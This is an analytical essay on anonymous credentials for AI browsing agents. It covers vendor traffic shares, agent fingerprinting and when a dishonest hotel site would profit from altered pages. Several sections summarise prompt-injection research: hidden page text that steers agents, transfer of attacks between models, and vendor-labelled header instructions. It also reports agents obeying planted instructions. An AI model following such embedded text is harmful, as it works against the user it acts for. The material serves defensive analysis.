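Real agent traffic is about as lopsided as the example. HUMAN Security, which filters automated visitors for websites, ranked Perplexity's Comet browser first in August in its monthly *State of Agentic Traffic* (2026). Meta launched Muse on 8 September, and by October Muse was sending 59% of agents' requests, according to HUMAN figures reported in Rijo's *AI agent traffic is now a two-company town* (2026).

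| | August 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Meta's Muse | Not yet launched | 59% |
| OpenAI's products | 31% | 30% |
| Perplexity's Comet | 41% | 4% |
| Anthropic and all others | 28% | 7% |
| Effective number of vendors | About 3.7 | About 2.7 |
| Chance of guessing the vendor | 41% | 59% |

The October figure of 2.7 treats Anthropic and the others as one vendor. If several companies share that traffic, the effective number is closer to 3. Vendors became easier to guess over the same two months, even though agents' total traffic grew roughly eightfold.

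These shares are only a rough guide to the crowd at any one hotel. HUMAN counts requests, so an agent that loads many pages counts for more than one that loads a few. Estimates also differ between companies. Pogorelec (2026) reported in *Half the AI bot traffic hammering your website comes from Meta* that DataDome put Muse at 33% of agentic browser traffic in September, while Rijo calculated about 40% for that month from HUMAN's data. DataDome detected Muse only in the last nine days of September.

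The crowd is also limited to vendors that adopt the credential. If Meta stayed out in October, OpenAI would have about 73% of the remaining traffic, slightly more than the largest vendor's share in the ten-vendor example.

### Mixing agents with people

An agent that carries its user's credential can hide among people as well as other agents. Packer (2026), in *Only 1 in 500 Visitors Is an AI Agent (So Far)*, found that agents made up 0.2% of 9.8 million visitors over 30 days, or about 19,600. Other bots made up 44%, and about one in 300 of the remaining visitors was an agent. A crowd that includes people could therefore be about 300 times as large as one made up only of agents, and the hotel's best guess about any member would be that no AI vendor was involved.

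Packer runs a bot-detection service, and the sites in his sample may have signed up because they already had trouble with bots. The service was about two months old and had a few dozen customers. Packer checked his result against figures from Clarity, Microsoft's analytics service, which had studied 5.2 million agent sessions across 230,511 projects, each roughly a website. That is about 23 sessions per project, or less than one a day. A small hotel with the same number of sessions would have a very small crowd if it ran its own Moderator for agents alone.

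However, the larger crowd helps only if the hotel can't tell agents from people in some other way, such as by how they type and scroll. If it can, each agent is again hidden only among other agents, and the choice of credential matters less than the agent's behavior.

### Splitting the crowd on purpose

A dishonest site can split a crowd into small groups and see which group a visitor belongs to. This is called partitioning, and it works without breaking any cryptography.

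The hotel could use a different key for each visitor. Suppose it is its own Moderator and keeps 1,000 keys. It issues the traveller's agent a credential under key 417, and when a visitor returns, it tries each key until one fits. The proof reveals nothing by itself, but the hotel recognises the agent because the proof verifies only under key 417. Rescorla and Barnes warn that a site acting as its own attester could do the same with endorsements. A site that wanted to learn only the vendor would need just one key per vendor.

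The hotel could also identify an agent's attester by changing the list of attesters it accepts. Suppose it normally accepts eight but sends the agent a list of only four. If the agent can produce a proof, its attester is one of those four. If it can't, its attester is probably one of the others. The hotel halves the remaining candidates again, and after three challenges it has identified the attester. With eight equally likely attesters, each answer reveals one bit. An agent could resist by refusing to answer several different lists from one site, but the hotel could then show each visitor a single short list and learn a little about each one's attester.

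Dates can also divide visitors. MoLE lets an agent prove that it received its endorsement within a particular period. If an attester gave every endorsement its own expiry time, accurate to the second, and the proof revealed it, there would be about 2.6 million possible times in a month. If the times were evenly spread, each would reveal about 21 bits, enough to single out an agent in a crowd of a million. Rounding the times to the day reduces this to about five bits. If all endorsements expire together at the end of the month, the date doesn't help tell agents apart.

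### Showing everyone the same keys

To prevent partitioning, agents need to know that everyone else sees the same keys, lists and dates. Schlesinger and colleagues give the job of ensuring this to the companies that make the agents' software, and suggest several ways to do it.

A mirror is a separate server that fetches a site's keys and attester list and gives the same copy to every agent that asks. The hotel sees only the mirror's request, so it can't prepare a special version for the traveller's agent. The agent has to trust the mirror not to help the hotel, and the mirror needs to pick up legitimate changes promptly. With a public log, the hotel instead publishes each key in a record that anyone can inspect, and agents refuse keys that don't appear in it. Outsiders would notice if the hotel published 1,000 keys, but only if they were watching the log.

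An agent can also keep its own copy of a site's settings and limit how often it accepts a change. Schlesinger and colleagues warn that this makes partitioning less effective but can't rule it out. If the hotel has only two versions of its list, an agent that accepts one change a month reveals at most one bit of identifying information a month. But if the hotel gives each visitor a unique key from the start, it can tell them apart without making any changes.

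Consistent settings can still be unsafe, because the hotel could show everyone the same list with a single attester on it. An agent would have to judge for itself whether a list was long and varied enough.

### Waiting until the crowd is large enough

Schlesinger and colleagues suggest that agents could hold back credentials until enough others have them. A vendor would let its agents collect endorsements from a new attester but mark them as unusable. Once the number of agents with such endorsements passed a threshold, the vendor would make all the endorsements usable. It could do the same with credentials from a new Moderator.

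The threshold protects individual agents better than it protects their vendor. Schlesinger and colleagues describe a company counting its own agents. If Birch waits until 10,000 of its agents hold endorsements from a new registry, each agent has 9,999 others to hide among, but the whole crowd may be Birch's. A threshold that protected Birch would have to count other vendors' agents too and require, for example, that no vendor had more than half of the endorsements. Competing companies would then have to share their user numbers or have someone add them up privately, as Mozilla proposes for reports of abuse.

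Waiting also makes it harder for new attesters to get started. Few people will collect an endorsement that nobody can use yet, so the count may never reach the threshold. A high threshold would favour organisations that already have millions of users.

The MoLE draft doesn't set a minimum size. Apple's minimum of hundreds of servers for each issuer counts sites, not visitors.

A sensible minimum crowd size depends on how much information leaks outside the credential. If ten bits leak and the agent should still be hidden among 100 visitors, the crowd has to start at 100 × 1,024, or about 100,000. If 15 bits leak, it has to start at about 3.3 million. There are too few vendors to set a minimum for them this way, since even one leaked bit would reduce October's effective number of vendors from 2.7 to about 1.4.

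### Clues that reveal the vendor

Some side channels, which MoLE's guarantees don't cover, identify only the user, but several can distinguish one vendor's agents from another's.

A network address can narrow down the vendor even if it doesn't belong to the vendor. Muse runs in a virtual machine in the cloud, and Pogorelec reports that 99.3% of the Muse requests in a DataDome sample came from cloud companies and content delivery networks. Suppose that the hotel receives 1,000 agent visits in October's proportions, and that half of the other vendors' visits also come from such addresses:

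| | Cloud address | Other address |
|---|---|---|
| Muse | 586 | 4 |
| Other vendors | 205 | 205 |
| Chance that the visitor is Muse | 74% | 2% |

Before seeing the IP address, the hotel would have put the chance that the agent was Muse at 59%, but a home address rules Muse out almost completely. The address is an even stronger clue when vendors publish their address ranges. *FP-Agent* (Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria, 2026) notes that some AI companies do this for their bots.

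Zychlinski explains that a web page can also detect an agent's browser extension by looking for the extension's unique ID or for files it loads into the page. This could affect many agents, since Anthropic's Claude extension for Chrome sent 22% of agents' requests in August. He also describes LLMmap, a technique that identifies an AI model's exact name and version from patterns in its answers to chosen questions. The hotel could put such a question in its booking form, next to a box for special requests.

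Security companies already recognise agents that don't identify themselves. Lagonsin (2026), in *AI agents surge on protected transactions, Arkose says*, reports that 97.7% of the legitimate agent sessions Arkose Labs recorded between July and September carried no verified identity, though Arkose still classified them as agents. HUMAN also publishes shares by product, which it works out partly from behaviour and partly from the names agents send. Neither company can count the agents it mistakes for people, so their figures don't show how often they fail to recognise agents.

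### What two experiments found

Researchers who send the agents themselves can measure that failure rate. *Whose Agent Are You?* ran its six agents 30 times each through the same seven pages, along with 30 people and three ordinary crawlers. The pages asked visitors to submit a form, scroll to a hidden passage, find a button that appeared only under the mouse pointer, answer a quiz and wait for a delayed message. The accuracy depended on which clues the classifier could use:

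| Clues | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Timing of requests | 86% |
| Set-up of the encrypted connection | 77% |
| Request headers | 82% |
| Behaviour on the page | 100% |
| All of these together | 100% |

The classifier could barely tell the agents from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI apart by their connections and headers, and it never correctly identified Google's Gemini from either one alone. It could distinguish the three agents by their mouse movements and keystrokes. The other three agents were open-source programs that all used the same OpenAI model, and the classifier could tell them apart too, so the software around a model leaves its own traces.

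The classifier took time to become this accurate. After three requests, its F1 score was just over 60%. This score accounts for both missed and mistaken identifications, and a perfect classifier gets 100%. Headers and connections were the most useful clues at first, but behaviour became more useful as the agent clicked and typed. The study suggests that a website could show visitors a harmless page first, then choose what to serve once it has identified them.

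FP-Agent was a larger test. Wang and colleagues ran seven agents 1,000 times each on a site where they booked a flight, shopped and wrote in a forum, and had 56 students do the same tasks. Telling the agents apart by details of the browser and computer gave an F1 score of about 80%, while using behaviour alone gave 99.9%.

The agents' typing was especially revealing. Manus held each key down for about 53 milliseconds, and Skyvern for about 11. Skyvern also entered most of a long text at once and typed only the last 20 characters. Claude usually filled in a field without pressing any keys. ChatGPT Agent pasted its text with Ctrl+V, even when its browser reported that it was running on a Mac, where the shortcut is Cmd+V.

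Behaviour was a weaker clue when the task was new. Wang and colleagues trained the classifier on two tasks and tested it on the third, and the score for behaviour alone fell to between 63% and 80%. Adding the browser details raised it back to between 93% and 97%. The hotel could avoid most of this drop by training on its own booking page. It would need to subscribe to each vendor's agent and have it book rooms a few dozen times, since *Whose Agent Are You?* needed only 30 runs per agent.

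Both experiments tested classifiers only on agents in their training data. Such a classifier has to assign an unfamiliar agent to one of the groups it was trained on. The market also changes quickly. OpenAI closed Atlas, one of the seven agents in FP-Agent, on 9 August, and neither study includes Muse, which sent most of the agent requests that HUMAN recorded in October. A hotel would have to keep collecting new recordings, which is easier for a security company that serves thousands of sites.

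The results are also less conclusive for a crowd that includes people. Using all its clues, the FP-Agent classifier made no mistakes on the recordings that Wang and colleagues had set aside for testing, but only about 109 of those came from people. Even if those recordings were independent, a classifier that mistakes nearly 3% of people for agents could make no errors on so small a sample. Suppose that the rate is 1%, and that 100,000 visitors include 350 agents, as Packer's figures suggest. The classifier would mistake about 1,000 people for agents, so roughly three-quarters of the visitors it flagged would be human. A credential shared with people could therefore still give agents some cover, even from a classifier that made no mistakes in testing.

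### Relays, uniform browsers and the user's own device

Vendors could hide some of these clues by sending traffic through a shared relay, by using the same browser build, or by running agents on their users' own devices. Each measure works on different clues:

| Clue | Shared relay | Uniform browser build | User's own device |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network address | Hides the vendor if several vendors use the relay | No effect | Hides the vendor but may identify the user |
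| Browser and connection | No effect | Hides the vendor if every vendor keeps to the build | Mostly reflects the user's machine |
| Typing, scrolling and clicking | No effect | Hides the vendor only if the build also controls these | No effect |
| The model's decisions | No effect | No effect | No effect |

If all six vendors sent their traffic through one relay, the hotel would see only the relay's address, but a relay that served only Birch would identify Birch. Someone would have to pay for the extra traffic, each request would take a longer route, and the relay's operator might learn which vendor's agents visit which sites. Sites might also block the shared address after abuse, although they could still admit agents with valid credentials.

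A uniform browser build would extend an existing similarity. Wang and colleagues found that Atlas, Claude and the open-source agent Browser Use had identical browser fingerprints on the same Mac, and their classifier often confused the three. But vendors would have to give up useful differences. ChatGPT Agent, for example, displays text unusually large, perhaps so that its model can read it more easily. Vendors would also have to update at the same time. If Birch installed a new version a week late, its agents would be the only ones using the old version that week.

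The build could also standardize how agents type and scroll, although timing is hard to control. Browser Use's code leaves 18 milliseconds between keystrokes, but Wang and colleagues measured an average gap of about 5 milliseconds at the website, probably because the browser had handled several keystrokes in a burst. Imitating people's slower and less regular typing would hide agents better but take longer.

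An agent on the traveller's own laptop uses her home address and, in many cases, her usual browser. This hides the cloud address that points to Muse but makes her easier to recognise. The 56 students in FP-Agent used their own computers and produced 57 different browser fingerprints, so a site could have recognised many of them on a second visit. The agent also stops when she closes the laptop, and a malicious page that hijacks the agent may be able to reach her files.

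None of these measures changes what an agent decides to do. In *Whose Agent Are You?*, the agents from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, along with Skyvern, skipped the page with the delayed message in every run. Only AutoGen and Browser Use clicked the button that appeared under the mouse pointer. Vendors would have to make their agents read pages and plan tasks in the same way to remove such differences, and they have little reason to agree to that because they compete on how well their agents do both.

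## Whether a large crowd prevents altered content

Suppose the credential does its job, and the hotel can't tell from it which of six vendors made the traveller's agent. It seems to follow that she will get the same honest page as everyone else. The reasoning has five steps:

1. To aim altered content at one vendor's agents, a site needs a way to single them out.
2. The credential removes the easiest way by hiding the vendor's name.
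3. Nothing else about the visit reveals the vendor.
4. The site could still alter the page for the whole crowd, but it would lose more than it gained.
5. The site therefore serves everyone the honest page.

A credential can hide the vendor's name, but an agent's typing and scrolling may still reveal it. Real sites may be worse than researchers at using these clues. Wang and colleagues' classifier detected all seven of their agents, while Cloudflare's bot detection caught one. Even without any clues, a hotel could alter the page for everyone, so whether a large crowd prevents altered content depends on how much the hotel would lose by doing that.

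### The cost of altering everyone's page

The following model is only an illustration. A site gains G from each visitor who falls for the altered page (a victim). It loses L on each visitor who sees the page and doesn't fall for it, for example because the agent gives up and books elsewhere. If victims make up a share s of N visitors, altering the page for everyone earns the site

N × (s × G − (1 − s) × L).

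This is positive when s is greater than L / (G + L).

Suppose the hotel hides a line in its page that steers one vendor's agents to the most expensive suite. If G is €10 and L is €40, altering the page pays only if more than 80% of visitors follow the hidden line. If G is €40 and L is €10, the threshold is 20%.

The number of visitors, N, doesn't affect the threshold because it multiplies the gains and losses equally. A page that earns the hotel €5,000 from 1,000 visitors earns it €500,000 from 100,000. In this model, an agent's protection comes from the share of visitors who would not fall for the page, so a large crowd of likely victims doesn't protect it.

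Anonymity still reduces what the hotel gains by altering its page. Suppose 300 of every 1,000 visitors are potential victims, with G at €40 and L at €10. A hotel that knew every visitor's vendor could alter the page for only those 300 and earn an extra €12,000. If it has to alter everyone's page, it also loses €7,000 on the other 700 visitors, which leaves €5,000. The credential removes more than half the gain, but the hotel still earns more than it would with an honest page.

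The values of G and L for real sites are unclear, but experiments show that a site can lose business when it tries to mislead agents. Korgul, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *It's a TRAP! Task-Redirecting Agent Persuasion Benchmark for Web Agents*, planted misleading buttons and links in copies of six popular websites and ran agents built on six models. In 948 of the 3,780 runs (25%), the agent clicked one. In another 639 runs, the agent encountered the planted text and then used up its 35 permitted steps without finishing the task. Some of those runs might have failed anyway, since the weakest model completed only 22% of its tasks on unaltered pages.

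*INFUSE* (2026), a test of hidden instructions on 19 models, found a similar drawback in a model that was hard to mislead. The instructions compromised Claude Haiku 4.5 in only 8.4% of runs, but the share of tasks it completed fell from 75.0% to 52.6%. A hotel would lose bookings from agents like that. GPT-5 often carried out the planted instructions alongside the user's request, and it completed the user's task in 94.3% of the attacked runs. A traveller with such an agent would get her room and might never complain.

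The share of victims also depends on how often the manipulation works. *INFUSE* reports an average success rate of 19.6% across all its models. Muse sent 59% of agent visits across the web in October. If it sends the same share of a hotel's agent visits and 20% of its agents fall for the page, victims make up about 12% of those visits. A vendor that makes its model harder to mislead therefore lowers s directly, whether or not its agents are anonymous.

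### Manipulation that works on other vendors' models

A page designed to mislead one vendor's agents may also mislead some of the others. If a fraction t of the other visitors fall for it, the effective share of victims is s + (1 − s) × t. With s = 0.3 and t = 0.5, this is 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.65. The table shows what the hotel would earn or lose from altering the page for 1,000 visitors:

| Gain per victim | Loss per other visitor | Threshold | 30% fall for it | 65% fall for it |
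|---|---|---|---|---|
| €10 | €40 | 80% | −€25,000 | −€7,500 |
| €10 | €10 | 50% | −€4,000 | +€3,000 |
| €40 | €10 | 20% | +€5,000 | +€22,500 |

In the middle row, the honest page is the better choice until the manipulation spreads to other vendors' agents.

Researchers have estimated t by taking manipulations that worked on one model and trying them on others. Korgul and colleagues did this with the planted buttons and links. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a public competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts to mislead 13 models. The researchers then replayed 2,679 of the successful attempts on all the models. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr, 2026) used a computer search to tune text to a small open model, then tried the text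 on seven other models.

| Experiment | Model that the manipulation first misled | Success on other models |
|---|---|---|
| Korgul and colleagues | GPT-5, the hardest of six to mislead | 74–90% |
| Korgul and colleagues | DeepSeek-R1, the easiest of the six | 26–54% |
| Dziemian and colleagues | Claude Opus 4.5, the hardest of 13 | 44–81% |
| Dziemian and colleagues | Qwen3 VL 235B, one of the easier models | 0% on Claude Opus 4.5, 25–64% on easier models |
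| Hofer and colleagues | Qwen3-4B, a small open model | 22–36% on larger Qwen models, under 8% on other companies' models |

Manipulations usually transfer from a resistant model to weaker ones, but often fail to transfer the other way. A hotel that can't tell vendors apart could therefore develop its page against the most resistant model and serve it to every agent. The manipulations that misled GPT-5 worked on the other five models 82.5% of the time on average. With s = 0.3, that raises the effective share to about 88%, above even the 80% threshold. The manipulations that misled DeepSeek-R1 worked on the other models 39.1% of the time on average, which would give an effective share of about 57%.

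These figures probably overstate what a hotel could achieve. They cover only manipulations that had already worked once, and such successes were rare against the best models. In the competition, 0.5% of attempts against Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded, and its row in the table is based on 44 successes. The competitors could also see the agent's conversation with its user, which a hotel can't, and they may have adapted manipulations from one model to another.

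Most of the models in these experiments date from 2025, but newer ones share the weakness. In *Climbing the Hill*, Yin, Jin and colleagues (2026) trained a program to write text that manipulates one OpenAI model. Without further training, the program misled six other recent models in 6.6% to 71.4% of single attempts. It wrote new text for each test, so the result shows that the program's skill carries over between models but doesn't measure how well any single page would carry over.

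Some manipulation works without being tuned to a particular model. Dark patterns are page designs that push visitors into choices they wouldn't otherwise make, for example by making the cheaper option tedious to select. *DECEPTICON* (2025) found every agent it tested highly susceptible to them. Designs that obstructed the user's preferred choice steered agents 89% to 97% of the time, depending on the type of agent. *Investigating the Impact of Dark Patterns on LLM-Based Web Agents* (2025) reports a lower average for obstruction, 52.2%, and large differences between products. The most susceptible agents, Skyvern and Browser Use, were also among the best at completing their tasks, so a site could mislead them and still keep their business.

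Knowing the vendor would still help a dishonest site. In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025), shopping agents built on different models gave significantly different weight to factors such as a product's price, rating and position on the page. A site that knew the model could change whichever factor would influence it most. But general persuasion also worked. When an AI model rewrote product descriptions to sell better, the product's market share rose by an average of 2.5 to 6 percentage points across the different agents.

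### Text that affects only one vendor's agents

A manipulation that fails on other models may suit the hotel even better. If other vendors' agents ignore the text and people can't see it, the hotel loses almost nothing by sending it to everyone, so L and the threshold are both close to zero. The hotel doesn't need to single out the intended agents, because only they react to the text.

Text tuned to one model can behave this way. *Manipulating LLM Web Agents with Indirect Prompt Injection Attack* (2025) describes page text that controlled an agent on the model the text was tuned to but failed on the two other models tested. The text that Hofer and colleagues tuned to Qwen3-4B worked less than 2% of the time on GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The drawback for the site is that much of this kind of text is gibberish and would look suspicious to anyone who found it.

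A site can also address a vendor by name. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* found instructions in response headers, which browsers don't display, under labels such as "X-ChatGPT" and "X-OpenAI". Every visitor receives the same headers, so the site doesn't need to know who is visiting. An agent that knows which product it belongs to could recognise a message meant for it. The practice is very rare. Each label accounted for 19 of the study's 15,387 instructions and appeared on only three hosts.

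These examples undermine the first step of the argument, that a site needs a way to single out its victims. But anonymity makes this form of targeting easier to discover. A hotel that doesn't know each visitor's vendor can't show the text only to one vendor's agents, so it has to put the text in everybody's page, where a researcher or a rival vendor's agent may find it. In the same study, closed commercial models pointed out the planted instruction in 25.1% of runs, compared with 4.8% for small open models.

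Discovery alone may not make a site stop. The study checked copies of the affected pages archived a year earlier, and about two-thirds of those it could retrieve already contained such instructions. Many of the instructions were defensive, such as those forbidding the reuse of personal information, so site owners had little reason to hide or remove them. A hotel steering guests to expensive suites would have more to lose from being discovered. But the study also found 1,040 instructions that promoted a product or other content, so some websites already alter the page for everyone in the hope of influencing any AI system that reads it.

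### Agents as a class

A credential that only agents can hold shows that its holder is an agent, and Rescorla and Barnes list separate content for bots as one use their draft can support. That content could be false, like the page that Zychlinski's test site showed to every agent.

In a crowd made up only of agents, no person would notice that something is wrong. Suppose the hotel quotes people €140 and all agents €160. Hiding the vendor doesn't prevent the overcharge, because every agent that books pays the extra €20. The hotel loses only the bookings of agents that find a cheaper room elsewhere.

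Merchants may already treat automated visitors differently as a group. In *Get In, Decide, Prove*, de Valois-Franklin, Bogdan and colleagues (2026) visited 555 merchants' websites with two test profiles. Neither profile could read the home page at 105 of the sites (18.9%). Among the 35 travel sites, the share was 43%. A changed price is harder for an agent to notice than an unreadable page, and the study didn't measure how often merchants change prices for agents.

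If agents carry their users' credentials instead, the hotel has to set one page for people and agents together. Suppose one visitor in 300 is an agent, as in Packer's figures. A visible change that fooled every agent but drove people away would pay only if the gain from each agent were more than 299 times the loss from each person. How much this protects the traveller depends on the kind of alteration:

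| Altered content | Crowd of agents only | Crowd of people and agents |
|---|---|---|
| Higher price | The hotel can charge all agents more | The hotel has to charge everyone more |
| Deceptive layout | Misleads many vendors' agents | Misleads people about as often as agents |
| Instructions that people can't see | Mislead the agents that obey them | Mislead the same agents, and people don't notice |

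The mixed crowd gives the most protection against selective pricing. A hotel that quotes everyone €160 has simply raised its price and will lose guests to cheaper hotels.

Deceptive layouts, however, work on people too. In *SusBench* (2025), 29 people avoided such designs 67.5% of the time, and five agents did so between 62.4% and 68.3% of the time. An agent in a mixed crowd would therefore face the same tricks as a human visitor and do about as well. According to the MIT Media Lab, image edits that researchers developed to sway AI models' choices also swayed people, so a site that serves such images to everyone would gain from both people and agents.

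Mixing people and agents protects least against hidden instructions, so agents still have to ignore them. Adding 299 people who can't see the hidden text to each agent's crowd lowers both the share of victims and the average loss per visitor, so the decision whether to include the text stays the same.

All of this assumes that an agent's behaviour doesn't identify it. Schlesinger and colleagues leave that to the makers of the agent's software.

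### What visitors ask for and who logs in

The hotel can alter the page for just one group of visitors, as long as it can recognise them, and the threshold then applies to the share of victims within that group. Suppose 30% of all visitors would fall for a false warning that only one room is left, but 85% of those looking for a room tonight would. With a threshold of 80%, the hotel would show the honest page to most visitors and the false warning to anyone who asked for tonight.

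Clues about the vendor have the same effect. In the earlier example, a cloud address raised the chance that an agent was Muse from 59% to 74%. If every Muse agent would fall for a page, and L is twice G, the threshold is 67%. The address would then raise the chance above the threshold, and the hotel would alter the page for visitors from cloud addresses even though it couldn't be sure which of them were Muse.

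No credential can hide the request, because the hotel needs the dates to answer it. The hotel can also infer from the request what kind of manipulation might work. Korgul and colleagues changed up to 20% of the wording of their planted text to fit the user's task, for example by mentioning details of a meeting that the agent had to look up. The attack's average success rate rose from 3.3% to 18.6% on a copy of Google Calendar and from 6.7% to 16.7% on a copy of the food-delivery site DoorDash. They tested only the two most vulnerable tasks, one on each site, and warn against generalising from such a small sample.

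Once the traveller's agent logs in, the hotel also knows whose agent it is. In testimony published by the US Senate Judiciary Committee (2026) in August, a witness said that digital platforms, including those using shopping agents, use consumer profiles to decide which products to show, what to recommend and how much to charge. A hotel with a record of how readily the traveller accepted the last price increase can quote her €160 without knowing anything about her agent's vendor.

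The agent can limit this by searching without an account and logging in only to pay. It can then compare the final total with the price it saw earlier and refuse to continue if the hotel has added €20. This protects the traveller only if the hotel shows prices to anonymous visitors. It also doesn't help with members-only offers, because the agent has no anonymous price to compare them with.

### Visits that double as checks

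Dishonest websites have long tried to avoid inspection. Zychlinski describes how they recognise search engines' crawlers and security companies' bots and show them a harmless page while attacking human visitors. They can easily use the same method to deceive any inspector that arrives under a name they know.

An anonymous credential makes it harder for the hotel to recognise an inspector. If a consumer group's agent holds the same kind of credential as the traveller's agent and behaves the same way, the hotel can't tell a test from a booking. The traveller's own visit could also serve as a check if her agent kept a record of the page and she let someone compare it with other guests' records.

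Checks add a cost to the model. Let c be the share of visits that are checks, and F the amount the hotel loses each time a check catches it, through fines, refunds or lost trust. Altering the page then earns c × F less per visitor. When G was €40, L was €10 and 30% of visitors were victims, the hotel earned an average of €5 per visitor. If one visit in 1,000 is a check, altering the page loses money once F exceeds €5,000.

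Checks work better against widespread alteration than against narrow targeting. If a check always detects an altered page, and a share c of visits are checked, a hotel that alters k pages escapes detection with probability (1 − c)ᵏ. With one check in 1,000 visits, its chance of escaping is 98% for 20 altered pages, 37% for 1,000 and less than 1% for 5,000. A credential that hides the vendor may force the hotel to alter thousands of pages to reach a few hundred victims, which makes detection much more likely.

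Recognising an altered page is harder than the calculation assumes. Two anonymous agents that ask for the same room at the same moment can discover whether the hotel quotes them different prices. But if it quotes every agent €160, their records will match, so somebody has to compare them with the page that people see. Finding hidden instructions requires examining the page's code. Hotels also change prices from hour to hour and test new designs on randomly chosen visitors, so a difference doesn't prove bad intent.

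A study of grocery prices shows how a coordinated check can deal with some of these problems. *Same Cart, Different Price* (Gardner and Gedye, 2026) tested whether the delivery company Instacart charges people different amounts for the same items. In five controlled experiments in September 2025, 437 volunteers looked up the same products at the same store at the same time and compared screenshots, so ordinary price changes over time couldn't explain the differences. The volunteers were people, so they didn't have to imitate any vendor's agent.

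It is unclear whether anyone has run a similar check with anonymous agents. To test the five-step argument directly, researchers could send two groups of identical agents to the same hotels' websites at the same time, from the same kinds of network address. One group would sign its requests with the vendor's name, and the other would present an anonymous credential shared by several vendors. If only the named agents received altered pages, hiding the name would have protected the others. Web Bot Auth already lets agents sign requests with a vendor's name, but the anonymous group would need websites that accept a credential such as MoLE's. So far, researchers have measured how well manipulation spreads between models and how well classifiers recognise agents. The claim that a real hotel would serve an honest page to a crowd of agents whose vendors it can't identify still rests on assumed values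 of G, L and F.

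## The case for requiring agents to name themselves

Suppose the traveller asks for two nights in Lisbon and her agent books three, with no refund. She tells her bank that she never agreed to the third night, and the bank takes the money back from the hotel. The hotel can't tell whether she changed her mind, the agent misread her request, or a thief was using her account. If it knew which vendor's agent made the booking, it could ask the vendor for a record of her instructions, but if the credential hides the vendor, the hotel has only her statement.

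Agents also make it harder to catch someone using a stolen password. A hotel can often notice when someone logs in to a guest's account from an unfamiliar computer. But if the guest and the thief both use Muse, both log-ins come from the same kind of cloud machine.

Publishers lose money when an agent reads a page for someone who never sees the advertisements. Tech Policy Press' *Cloudflare wades into the battle over AI consent and compensation* mentions a sports site that reportedly got 13 million visits a month from AI bots but just 600 human users. That example concerns crawlers, but someone who has a personal agent summarise an article doesn't see the advertisements either.

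Someone who acts for another person may know too little about what that person wants, or may serve them badly. Economists call this a principal-agent problem, and Komaitis and Chowdhury (2026) argue in *The Internet Was Built For Human Agency* that AI agents have it on a much larger scale. When a human travel agent books the wrong room, the hotel usually knows which agency to call.

### Cloudflare's Intermediation Principle

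Cloudflare's *Agents aren’t humans (but they kinda are)* (2026), a position paper by Bryan Becker dated 5 November, turns these complaints into a general rule. It concerns agents that run on a company's servers, such as Muse and OpenAI's dots, because a website deals with those agents instead of the people using them. VPNs and other older intermediaries also hide users, but a site could block them and ask customers to switch them off. According to Rijo, Becker argues that that approach stops working once most traffic comes from agents. He doesn't say when that will happen, and agents are still a small share of visitors.

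The Intermediation Principle holds that the business relationship between a user and a site, and everyone's security responsibilities, "must be upheld regardless of intermediation". A hotel, for example, should be able to recognise, serve and hold accountable a guest who sends an agent, just as if she came herself. Becker adds that the agent and its operator must be recognisable too, because an agent can do things no person could, such as working around the clock and in parallel.

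The principle also limits what a site can reasonably ask. A person who opens the hotel's website to look at prices doesn't have to say who she is, so under the principle her agent shouldn't have to reveal her identity either. The site has a better case for asking for the vendor's name, since ordinary browsers already send theirs in the User-Agent header. But a dishonest hotel gains more from knowing an agent's maker than a browser's, because an agent also decides what to do about the page, while a browser only displays it.

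The paper sets out a four-level scale of user identity and announces a Trusted Agent Delegation coalition, which is to take the work to standards bodies including the IETF. Rijo noted on 8 November that the coalition's members were unnamed, so it is hard to judge how many vendors support it. Cloudflare has a commercial interest in the outcome. The day before the paper appeared, Cloudflare's *See the agents, set the terms* (2026) introduced tools for managing personal agents, which let site owners see which agents visit and block some of them only on pages with advertisements.

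### A code for each user

Even if the hotel knows an agent belongs to Birch, it may not want to punish all of Birch's customers for one fraudster. Cloudflare's documentation page *Verified bots* uses the term "Intermediary" for an agent that many people can operate, and warns that a site may trust the company behind it without trusting everyone who uses it. Cloudflare is experimenting with forwarding information about the end user to the site. Its Hashed User ID lets a site act against a single account behind a shared agent.

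Hashing a customer's account number lets a website recognize that customer across requests, because the same input always produces the same code. Suppose Birch, an agent vendor, signs each request in its own name and adds this hash, and one customer's code is 7F3A. If that customer tests a stolen card on a hotel's website, the hotel can block 7F3A without blocking Birch's other customers. If the hotel learns of the fraud only when the card's owner complains three weeks later, it can still find the code in its logs, block it and send it to Birch, which can look up the account. The hotel doesn't learn the customer's name unless Birch discloses it.

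How much such a code hides depends on what Birch hashes. If Birch hashed only email addresses, the hotel could hash every address on its guest list and look for 7F3A among the results. Birch can prevent this by adding a secret number before hashing. If it also adds each site's domain, the traveller has one code at the hotel and another at her bank, so the two can't use the codes to match their records.

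| | Named agent with a hashed user code | Hidden credential with a balance, such as ACT |
|---|---|---|
| Does the site learn the vendor? | Yes | Not from the credential |
| Can the site recognise a returning user? | Yes | Not from the credential |
| Can the site act on a complaint after three weeks? | Yes, by blocking the code | No |
| Who can trace the user? | The vendor | Nobody, from the credential alone |
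| How does a blocked fraudster start again? | By opening another account with a vendor | By getting another endorsement |

The code works better against fraud that is discovered late. But it doesn't make new identities more expensive, and the hotel has to trust Birch to give each account one permanent code.

The drawback is that the hotel can track a guest who hasn't logged in and base its prices on her record. Naming Birch also still exposes her to altered content aimed at Birch's agents. Cloudflare itself had earlier rejected extending Web Bot Auth to individual users because the risk to their privacy was too great. Giving each user a different code on each site reduces that risk, but each site can still build a history of each user.

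### Why Cloudflare also backs PACT

Cloudflare is promoting named agents while also helping to develop PACT, which lets a visitor stay anonymous. Cloudflare's *Building an open Agentic Internet*, by Galilee, Papper and Galloni, gives the two approaches different roles. Web Bot Auth identifies the bot, so that publishers can decide which bots they welcome. PACT lets other sites rely on one site's knowledge of a human. For example, a shop that knows a customer from her log-ins or purchases can issue her a token, which her agent can present elsewhere without revealing who she is.

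Dane Knecht, Cloudflare's technology chief, told SecurityBrief that existing tools are too coarse for AI traffic. Neither of the two systems has to sort visitors into bots and humans, so both also fit Cloudflare's (2026) observation that some bots are welcome and some humans are not.

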